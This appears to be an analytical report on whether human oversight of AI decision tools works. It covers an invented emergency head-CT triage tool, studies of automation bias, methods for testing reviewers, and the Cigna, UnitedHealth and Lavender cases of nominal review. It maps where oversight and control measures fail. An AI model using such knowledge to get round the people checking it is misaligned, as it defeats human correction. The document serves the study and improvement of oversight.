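
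### The written requirement

The table sets the draft's single sentence beside a requirement that could replace it. The numbers are still invented.

| | "The head CT tool operates under meaningful human control." | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "Human" | The duty radiologist is responsible for the order of the emergency head CT list, and must have completed the hospital's training on this tool within the past year. |
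| Power | "Control" | The duty radiologist may move any scan or switch off the reordering without asking permission. If an emergency doctor marks a scan as urgent, the tool must not move it down the list. |
| Time | Not stated | A radiologist reads every unflagged scan within 30 minutes of its reaching the list. If a scan has waited 20 minutes and the duty radiologist can't read it in time, they call in the second radiologist. |
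| Standard | "Meaningful" | Each month, radiologists must read at least 95% of unflagged scans on time during day shifts, and at least 95% during night shifts. If they miss either target, the medical director has one week to add staff, change the tool's settings or switch off the reordering, and must publish the reason for the choice. |
| Evaluator | Not stated | The patient safety office, which doesn't report to radiology, calculates both figures from the log. It reviews every late scan for harm, and each month a radiologist from another hospital re-reads a sample of scans. |

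The replacement is much longer, and it will need revision when the tool or the staffing changes. It still contains judgements. By choosing a 95% target, the hospital accepts that some patients will wait too long, and it should be able to explain to them why it didn't choose 99%.

The replacement leaves out the word "control" without losing anything. Two inspectors with the same month's log should now agree on whether the department met its targets. If they think 30 minutes is too long for a patient with a possible clot, they can raise that with the doctors who chose it.

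## Testing whether the people in charge can correct the system

The hospital's new requirement gives radiologists 30 minutes to read each unflagged scan. They could meet that limit every night and still agree with the tool each time it misses a bleed. Like nearly every rule on human oversight, the requirement relies on the assumption that a trained person who sees a wrong output will notice and correct it. The hospital can test this assumption, and researchers have already tested versions of it in medicine, hiring and lending.

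### Noticing errors without adding new ones

The head CT tool can miss a bleed, or raise a false alarm by flagging a scan with no bleeding. A reviewer should detect both mistakes, but can also do damage by overruling a correct result.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats this work as signal detection, a way of studying how people tell a real signal from misleading ones. Reviewers collect cues, such as a faint bright patch on the scan or symptoms that don't fit the tool's result, until they have enough evidence to intervene. Reviewers who intervene on weak evidence catch more errors but also overturn more correct results. Judging a reviewer therefore requires counting both the errors they catch and the errors they add.

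Automation bias can lead a radiologist to miss a bleed because the tool didn't flag it, or to report one that isn't there because the tool did. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Bürger, Amann and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* that people may trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does, and that both errors can do harm. Training that only makes radiologists more suspicious of the tool may replace one error with the other.

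### Two reviewers with the same override rate

In an invented example, the tool analyses 10,000 head CT scans, of which 500 show bleeding. It misses 50 of these and raises 475 false alarms. Reviewer A studies the scans and overrules the tool 404 times. Reviewer B also overrules it 404 times, but picks those scans at random.

| | Tool alone | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses corrected | – | 20 of 50 | about 2 of 50 |
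| False alarms corrected | – | 285 of 475 | about 19 of 475 |
| Correct flags wrongly reversed | – | 9 of 450 | about 18 of 450 |
| Correct clearances wrongly reversed | – | 90 of 9,025 | about 365 of 9,025 |
| Total overrides | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Missed bleeds after review | 50 | 39 | about 66 |
| False alarms after review | 475 | 280 | about 820 |

Reviewer A leaves 50 − 20 + 9 = 39 missed bleeds and 475 − 285 + 90 = 280 false alarms. Reviewer B overrules the tool on about 4% of the scans in every group, whether the tool was right or wrong. Because most of the tool's results are right, most of B's changes introduce errors.

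Both reviewers have an override rate of 4%, but only A improves on the tool. A third reviewer who never disagreed with the tool would miss 50 bleeds, more than A but fewer than B. A manager who took a low override rate as a sign of inattention would prefer B to this third reviewer, and more patients would go home with a bleed.

Time per case can also mislead. A very short time, as when insurance reviewers sign refusals in seconds, is good evidence that nobody studied the case. But B could spend as long on every scan as A does, and a long reading time may mean that the radiologist was careful, confused or doing something else.

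The reviewers differ clearly on two other rates. A overrules the tool in 305 of the 525 cases where it is wrong (58%) and in 99 of the 9,475 where it is right (1%), while B overrules it in 4% of each. The hospital should also report bleeds and clear scans separately, because the 58% comes mostly from false alarms, and A corrects only 40% of the misses, which are the more dangerous errors.

The example also shows why a good tool is hard to oversee. Let *m* be the share of the tool's misses that a reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of its correct flags that they wrongly reverse. The reviewer reduces the number of missed bleeds only if:

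50 × *m* > 450 × *r*, or *m* > 9 × *r*

Reviewer A passes, correcting 40% of misses and wrongly reversing 2% of correct flags. If the vendor then improves the tool so that it misses only 10 of the 500 bleeds, a reviewer needs *m* to be more than 49 times *r* to pass. Working as before, A corrects 4 misses but wrongly reverses about 10 correct flags, which leaves about 16 missed bleeds instead of 10. The review now does harm on this measure, even though A's performance hasn't changed, so a test from before a software update may no longer apply after it.

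### Doctors who get wrong advice

In the most direct experiments, researchers give doctors advice that contains deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases.

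The physicians who got the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training and the freedom to ignore the advice evidently didn't prevent the harm. But every physician could use the model, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

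*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below its starting level. It also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure must refer to the odds rather than the probability, unless the participants were right less than 10% of the time without help.

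Noticing that advice is bad doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians rated a model's biased responses lower, but after reading those responses they often kept their original answers or changed to worse ones. Seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. However, these results are weak evidence of automation bias, because the estimates are imprecise (one odds ratio is somewhere between 6 and almost 5,900) and a physician who kept the same answer may have resisted the advice.

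A 2026 trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. There were also no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

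The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct copying, which seems a little strong. A doctor who accepted a correct assessment without thinking could write the same note as one who had worked it out. The comparison also included no planted errors, so it can't show how often the doctors would have caught one. It does suggest that results from written cases, where half the advice may be wrong and no patient is at risk, don't transfer directly to a clinic.

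### Losing the skill to check

People may also become worse at checking a tool because they use it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland where doctors had started using AI that points out possible growths. The researchers compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after, counting only examinations done without it.

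Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points is large for such a short period, and the doctors were experienced.

The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, not whether they correct an AI's mistakes. But these skills overlap, since a radiologist who corrects a miss has to find a bleed the tool didn't point out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites the study as a sign of a wider dilemma, in which using AI may weaken the expertise needed to oversee it. One study of one procedure can't establish how common this is, but it is a good reason for the hospital to test its radiologists without the tool before they start using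 it and every year afterward.

### Whether reviewers reduce discrimination

Lawmakers also expect human oversight to protect people from discrimination, but the evidence conflicts. The favourable result comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of CVs for candidates to contact. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, an AI system recommended candidates, and the recruiter could consider them or go straight to a manual search.

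Kaya and Bogers compared how often qualified men and women were chosen as candidates. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates.

This is a large study of real work, but the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly according to the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The jobs where they used them may therefore have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. The database also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which many employers don't do. The recruiters could also add candidates of their own, so a reviewer who can only accept or reject the AI's list might not achieve the same result.

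*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a much less favourable result from a randomised experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed. One group had no AI. A second got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

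The participants followed both systems about equally. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italians. So the warning and the power to overrule the AI weren't enough to stop its bias from affecting decisions.

Even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, though, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time, so counting overrides alone would make their oversight look better than it was. Their own preferences for certain genders and nationalities also affected their choices, about as much with AI as without it.

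In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion mainly for reviewers who get a warning and a choice. It doesn't show what would happen if somebody monitored the reviewers' decisions and told them about any pattern, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend.

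### What earlier studies found

Researchers had noticed these problems in breast screening by 2004, when Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues found that people who read mammograms (breast X-rays) with computer prompts were less likely to detect cancers the computer had left unmarked than people who read them without prompts. An unflagged head CT scan carries the same risk.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known mammography experiment, a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

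| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong on more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to the review, the AI was simulated, so the figures show how people respond to what they think is AI advice, not how they work with a real product. A system that was wrong in 30% of cases would also be unusually inaccurate, and radiologists might learn to distrust it after months of use.

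In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *Humanwashing* reports that the combination tended to lose performance on decision tasks and gain on tasks that involved creating something. It also reports that the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but did better than the people alone when they were better than the AI.

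*Humanwashing* infers that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues doesn't establish that, because it compares people working with AI against whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. If an AI's accuracy improves from 80% to 95% and that of a doctor using it improves from 82% to 90%, the doctor using AI does worse than the AI alone, but patients are better off than before. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI usually did better than people alone. Their results are a good reason not to assume that a doctor will improve on an AI's performance, though they give little reason to keep AI from doctors.

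Another 2024 study, a randomised trial of 50 physicians, fits this pattern. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on each case, 519 and 565 seconds, so the timing didn't show that physicians were failing to benefit from good advice.

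Since then, a Pakistani trial has shown that doctors trained in AI still follow its bad advice even when using that advice is optional, and newer work has begun to test remedies. This body of research is still small, relies mostly on written cases, and uses models that newer ones have replaced. Better models don't necessarily make people better at checking them, because when errors are rarer, reviewers get less practice at catching them and have more correct results that they could wrongly change.

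### Ben Green's argument against oversight policies

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and made the most influential case against relying on human review. He argued that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research suggests people mostly can't. He also argued that the policies do harm, because promising human oversight lets an agency more easily adopt a flawed algorithm and then blame the person in charge when it goes wrong. *Humanwashing* quotes his description of this as a "loophole".

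As well as wanting evidence beforehand that people can oversee a system, Green thought agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all.

The experiments on wrong advice and discrimination support Green's first argument, at least for people who get an AI's recommendation and little help in judging it. They don't test his second argument, which is plausible but rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement. A study in which radiologists miss errors doesn't show whether a hospital bought the tool because it expected radiologists to catch them. Testing that would require studying how organisations decide to buy systems and whom they blame when something goes wrong.

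In the main reply, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues accept that the results are mixed but point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors. They argue that success depends on the system's design, the person and the working conditions, all of which an organisation can change. The evidence varies between the usual proposals.

Selecting more experienced people may improve oversight. The mammography experiment suggests that experienced readers resist bad advice better. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) also suggests this. It was a simulation with 20 residents (doctors in specialist training), and those at the higher training level were much less susceptible (an odds ratio of 0.09). However, the study was small and used written descriptions instead of images. Kaya and Bogers also cite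 a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

Twenty hours of AI training didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from the AI's errors. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that AI support brings larger benefits when doctors also get training or work with the AI more collaboratively, but this doesn't show that training helps them catch errors.

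The proposal to give reviewers more time has the weakest evidence, because none of the trials described here varied the time available. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than a radiologist usually spends on a head CT scan, and many still made errors. Reviewers need enough time to examine each case, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, so longer shifts could make their checking worse.

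The proposal for better interfaces has the best direct evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate the model had been in earlier tests and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

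The interval is wide, and the physicians may have followed the traffic light instead of the recommendation. If all the models made the same mistake, a green light could make automation bias worse. Explanations have worked less well than warnings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing an AI's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

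Sterz and colleagues describe a different approach, in which the machine offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the list has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. This has improved accuracy on some tasks, but partly by removing the human from the easier decisions, which wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks every patient is owed a human decision.

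So the reply succeeds against the claim that oversight can never work, but Green's demand for evidence beforehand still applies to a hospital that hasn't changed or tested anything.

### How to test reviewers

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to check whether oversight meets a legal requirement. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether staff have been trained and whether a stop button exists. Or researchers can observe whether the people in charge detect and correct wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap, but a hospital can tick every item without effective oversight. Empirical tests are expensive and need people who know how to design them, and the results may not apply to another department.

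Langer and colleagues suggest using an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. Testing only in those cases would save money, but a clear result can also be wrong. Reviewer B could have a certificate, a stop button and a quiet office and still be unable to correct the system. For a tool that can delay emergency treatment, the hospital should do at least one empirical test even if the checklist result is perfect. There are four practical kinds of empirical test.

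The hospital can test a radiologist with **planted errors**. It takes old scans with known answers, attaches a mixture of right and wrong results from the tool, and puts them among the radiologist's ordinary work. Airport security does something similar, using software to add pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The test needs correct results too, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. The test directly measures both rates that separate Reviewer A from Reviewer B.

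Experts have to prepare the scans, and reading them takes radiologists' time away from patients. Using a copy of the reading list is safer because no test scan can delay a real one, but radiologists who know it is a test will probably pay more attention. Small tests are also imprecise. If a radiologist catches 4 of 10 planted misses, their true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. With 40 out of 100, the range is 30% to 50%. Most departments could not plant 100 misses for each radiologist, so they may have to test the team as a whole.

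**First readings without the AI.** The radiologist records a finding before seeing the tool's result, then gives a final answer after seeing it. Once somebody establishes which answers were right, the hospital can see how often radiologists changed a wrong answer to a right one, and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Only this test of the four routinely shows how well radiologists work alone, which the hospital needs to know if it is worried about lost skills.

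The extra step takes time. A radiologist who expects help from the tool may also rush the first reading, while another may become attached to that reading and reject good advice. The reordered list also gives away the tool's answer, because a scan at the top has probably been flagged. The hospital would have to shuffle the list for the test, preferably using scans that aren't urgent.

**Audited samples.** Another radiologist re-reads some scans afterwards. This tests ordinary, unstaged work, but the result depends on which scans are chosen. Suppose that, in the invented example, the auditor re-reads 500 randomly chosen scans that each reviewer cleared. On average, the auditor would find about 2 missed bleeds for Reviewer A and 4 for Reviewer B, a difference that could easily be luck. If the auditor instead re-reads each reviewer's 404 overrides, A was right in 305 (75%) and B in about 21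 (5%).

Auditors who check only overrides will therefore quickly spot a reviewer who overrides at random, but they can't find the 30 misses that A never noticed. The hospital needs some of both samples, plus extra scans from groups for which the tool is known to be weak. Auditors make mistakes too, and if they can see the tool's result, they may have the same automation bias as the first radiologist. They should read the scans without seeing that result, and use later scans or the patient's final diagnosis to settle doubtful cases.

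**Patient outcomes.** The hospital can compare deaths, disability or treatment delays under different arrangements, for example by alternating between two forms of review from week to week. Patients care most about these results, and no other test shows whether correcting the tool helps them. But serious harm from a missed bleed is rare, and staffing or the mix of patients can affect the figures. Reviewer A prevents only 11 missed bleeds in 10,000 scans, and not all of those would have led to lasting harm. A single hospital might need years to see a difference, and the vendor will have changed the tool by then.

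All four tests need an agreed right answer. A later scan can usually provide one for bleeding, but there may be none for fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a recruitment system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which could count as unfair under a limit set by the provider. But the person overseeing the system may have to decide whether it is unfair, and with so few candidates the difference is only one invitation. An examiner can't mark that decision right or wrong until somebody has settled what fairness requires. If reviewers fail such a test, the hospital or employer may have a theoretical gap rather than a problem with its staff.

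For the head CT tool, a sensible start would be a planted test before the tool goes live, monthly checks of overrides and cleared scans, and a sample of first readings each year. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. The arithmetic for the improved tool is a reason to repeat the planted test after any update that changes how many bleeds the tool misses. The test should also record how long each correction took, because a late correction doesn't help a patient who has already waited.

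The hospital should decide what counts as failure before it sees any results. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, argued in a policy brief that if tests show human oversight fails to prevent harm or makes it worse, nobody should rely on that oversight. The hospital may still be able to keep using the tool. If radiologists reverse too many correct flags, it could require a second opinion before anyone dismisses one. If they rarely notice bleeds the tool missed, it could switch off the reordering so that patients with unflagged scans keep their place in the queue.

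## Recognising a label that stands in for a justification

Suppose the hospital's radiologists pass every test. They correct most of the tool's misses, rarely reverse a correct flag, and read every unflagged scan within 30 minutes. The board then renews the contract because the tool is "under meaningful human control". For the same money, the hospital could have hired a second night radiologist and had every scan read within ten minutes. The label is accurate, but the decision may still be bad because nobody compared the tool with the alternative.

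### Why control doesn't make a use responsible

Hille and colleagues gave the argument behind the labelling gap in a few sentences of their review. It has five steps.

1. Suppose that people do have meaningful human control over a system.
2. This doesn't settle whether it is responsible to use the system in a particular setting, which also depends on the institutions and moral views there.
3. So people could have meaningful human control over a system that it is irresponsible to use.
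4. Judging the control and judging the use are therefore different evaluations.
5. Control may be a condition, perhaps even a necessary one, for holding somebody responsible. But it can't replace an ethical assessment or a public debate about the use.

Step 3 doesn't quite follow from step 2, because a question can be open even if the answer could never be "no". Step 3 needs an example, and the renewed contract is one.

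The argument also uses "responsible" in two senses. A driver who deliberately speeds past a school is responsible for the danger, meaning that they must answer for it, and is also driving irresponsibly. Hille and colleagues move from using a system irresponsibly to attributing responsibility without separating these senses. The distinction helps their case, because control makes it easier to say who must answer for a bad use even though it doesn't make the use any better.

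### If control already includes moral reasons

The argument is easiest to accept if control means only the power to intervene. But tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, and one of those might be that the money would help more patients if the hospital spent it on a radiologist. If the tool keeps running anyway, it doesn't track that reason, so it isn't under meaningful human control in this sense. Step 3 would then be false, because nobody could have this kind of control over a system and use it irresponsibly.

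Whether this objection works depends on whose reasons count. In their blog post, Hille and colleagues describe tracking as acting in accordance with the moral reasons "of those involved". Those people may have bad reasons or have overlooked good ones. A system that followed their reasons would be under control but could still be irresponsible to use, so step 3 holds.

If all good reasons count, including reasons not to use the system, and only good reasons count, the objection succeeds. But then nobody can know that a tool is under meaningful human control until they have weighed all those reasons, and weighing them is the ethical assessment. The label would be a result of the assessment and couldn't replace it. Step 5 therefore holds even if step 3 doesn't.

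A vendor can exploit the difference between the two senses. The label in the brochure is accurate in the weak sense, because a radiologist can dismiss a flag, but the board then draws a conclusion that follows only from the strong sense. A buyer can prevent this by asking which sense the vendor means and holding the vendor to it throughout.

### Washing, and who takes the blame

In the same post, Hille and colleagues warn against "MHC-washing", or applying the term like a sticker, without any theory behind it or practical consequences. They compare it to greenwashing, or making a product look better for the environment than it is.

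*Humanwashing* makes a similar charge against the phrase "human in the loop". When someone operates a robot remotely, its sensors send them information and they send instructions back, which forms a real loop. In everyday speech, however, a person "in the loop" is kept informed but not expected to act. The paper argues that most decision systems in use have no such return path for instructions, so the phrase suggests control when the person may only be receiving information.

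The paper advises asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. If no effect is evident, the paper concludes that the claim is probably humanwashing. That conclusion is a little hasty, since the evidence may be missing because nobody has done the study, but its absence is still a good reason to ask the vendor for a study. "Washing" also suggests that somebody is trying to improve appearances, but a labelling gap can arise without that motive. The hospital's board may sincerely believe that control is reason enough.

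A label can also affect what happens after an accident. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame nevertheless went to the operators.

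The self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg is a less clear case. Arizona prosecutors charged the test driver and not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. An operator can be partly at fault and still take more blame than their share of control justifies.

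Elish worked from case studies, so her article can't show how common this is. It does suggest a question for the hospital's lawyers, because a policy that reassures the board by naming a radiologist also gives people someone to blame.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Health insurers often promise that a doctor will decide whether treatment is medically necessary. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the American insurer Cigna. The system compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for a given diagnosis. According to former employees and internal documents, claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

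At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. Three doctors appear to account for about 264,000 of them, and one of the three rejected 121,000. If that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, he or she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. This estimate depends on the reported number of claims but not on the disputed average.

Cigna told the reporters that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient is refused care, because the review comes after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and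 approve a denial if they agree with it. Cigna (2025) has also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx may well be too simple to call AI, but the doctor's role raises the same question either way.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), which allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the order isn't a finding that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. On that assumption, Drozd concluded that the algorithm, not a doctor, had denied the claims, and that a doctor working so fast couldn't even oversee it. Cigna's argument that its doctors could approve or deny each claim did not persuade him.

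He did decide one factual point on the evidence, in Cigna's favour. He found that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had not gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that these three had no such letters. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence.

Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. Cigna says he did so because the plaintiffs could not point to anything in their plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. The remaining claims concern Cigna's duties in running the plans and a California law on who may deny care. The case is therefore mostly about whether patients got the review they were promised, rather than whether Cigna should have paid for their tests.

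The case was still far from a verdict in August 2026. Another plaintiff had left, so two remained (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced almost 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs were due to seek permission in October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients, and the court had set a trial for 30 November 2027.

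### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns patients who needed care after leaving hospital, such as in a nursing home. They had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled Americans. A UnitedHealth company, naviHealth, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need such care. The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for care based on these estimates instead of doctors' judgement.

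Their most quoted allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base it on appeals, claiming that about nine in ten appealed denials are reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Patients may be more likely to appeal if they have a strong case or relatives with time to help, so 90% is the reversal rate for a tiny and probably unusual group. A rate that high is a good reason to check a random sample of the denials that weren't appealed.

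UnitedHealth says that the program doesn't make coverage decisions and is only a guide to the care a patient may need. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the judge noted that the company calls the plaintiffs' premise "faulty" and left that question for later. She also cited a US Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the program caused the increase, because UnitedHealth could have changed its policies at the same time.

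Federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' claims, but the contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company must now hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code or data. That division seems sensible because the code could show how the program arrives at 17 days, but not whether a doctor was free to choose 25.

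In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). No judge had decided whether nH Predict replaced the physicians.

### What US laws now require of the reviewer

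The California clause in the Cigna case allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. It specifies who must decide but not what deciding involves. An insurer therefore has a reason to put a doctor's signature at the end of an automated process, much as the GDPR gives companies a reason to add a human whose role is only nominal.

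Newer laws are more specific. Since January 2025, California has required the reviewer to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where it applies, the patient's clinical history. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. In September 2025, Texas began prohibiting automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and to have a physician or other suitable professional review a denial before issuing it.

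A doctor who sees only a procedure, a code and a coverage policy would find it hard to show that they had considered the patient's circumstances as California now requires. But these laws don't set a minimum time per case, and "partly" will need interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether software has partly made the decision if it only sorts claims into a pile that doctors nearly always reject. Many large employers also pay for their workers' care directly, and federal law exempts most of those plans from state insurance rules.

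### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an account of an Israeli military system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked up to 37,000. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were not militants, or had only loose links to them. If that rate applied to the whole list, it would mean about 3,700 people.

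The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. Outsiders can't check either account against a log, so the officers' figure of 20 seconds and the army's description of what its analysts do both remain unproven.

The two insurers and the army each answered that the software is an aid and that a person makes the decision. This may be true in all three cases, but it isn't by itself a reason to think the decisions were good. Four checks can help to find out whether there is such a reason.

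### Delete the label

The simplest check is to cross out every mention of the human and see whether a justification remains.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, gave a real argument for automatic denials that doesn't need a doctor. He argued that the list stops payments for care that patients don't need, and that reviewing small claims individually can cost more than paying them. This argument depends on the quality of the list. When Cigna added a test for nerve damage, its staff reportedly expected about 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Those figures don't show how many of the patients needed the test.

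Nick van Terheyden's case suggests how such a system can go wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer pointed out that the test had confirmed a deficiency, and Cigna paid.

UnitedHealth's remaining claim is that a prediction helps people plan a patient's care. That justifies showing the prediction to a nursing home, but ending payment on the predicted day needs a reason about the patient.

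If we cross out the army's reference to its analysts, we still have to ask whether killing a particular person is worth the expected harm to civilians. Verifying who the person is can't answer that. The officers also said that their superiors had set limits on how many civilians a strike on a junior militant was allowed to kill, in some cases 15 or 20. If so, people chose those limits deliberately and with full control. The limits would then be a clear example of Hille and colleagues' third step, since human control did not make them acceptable.

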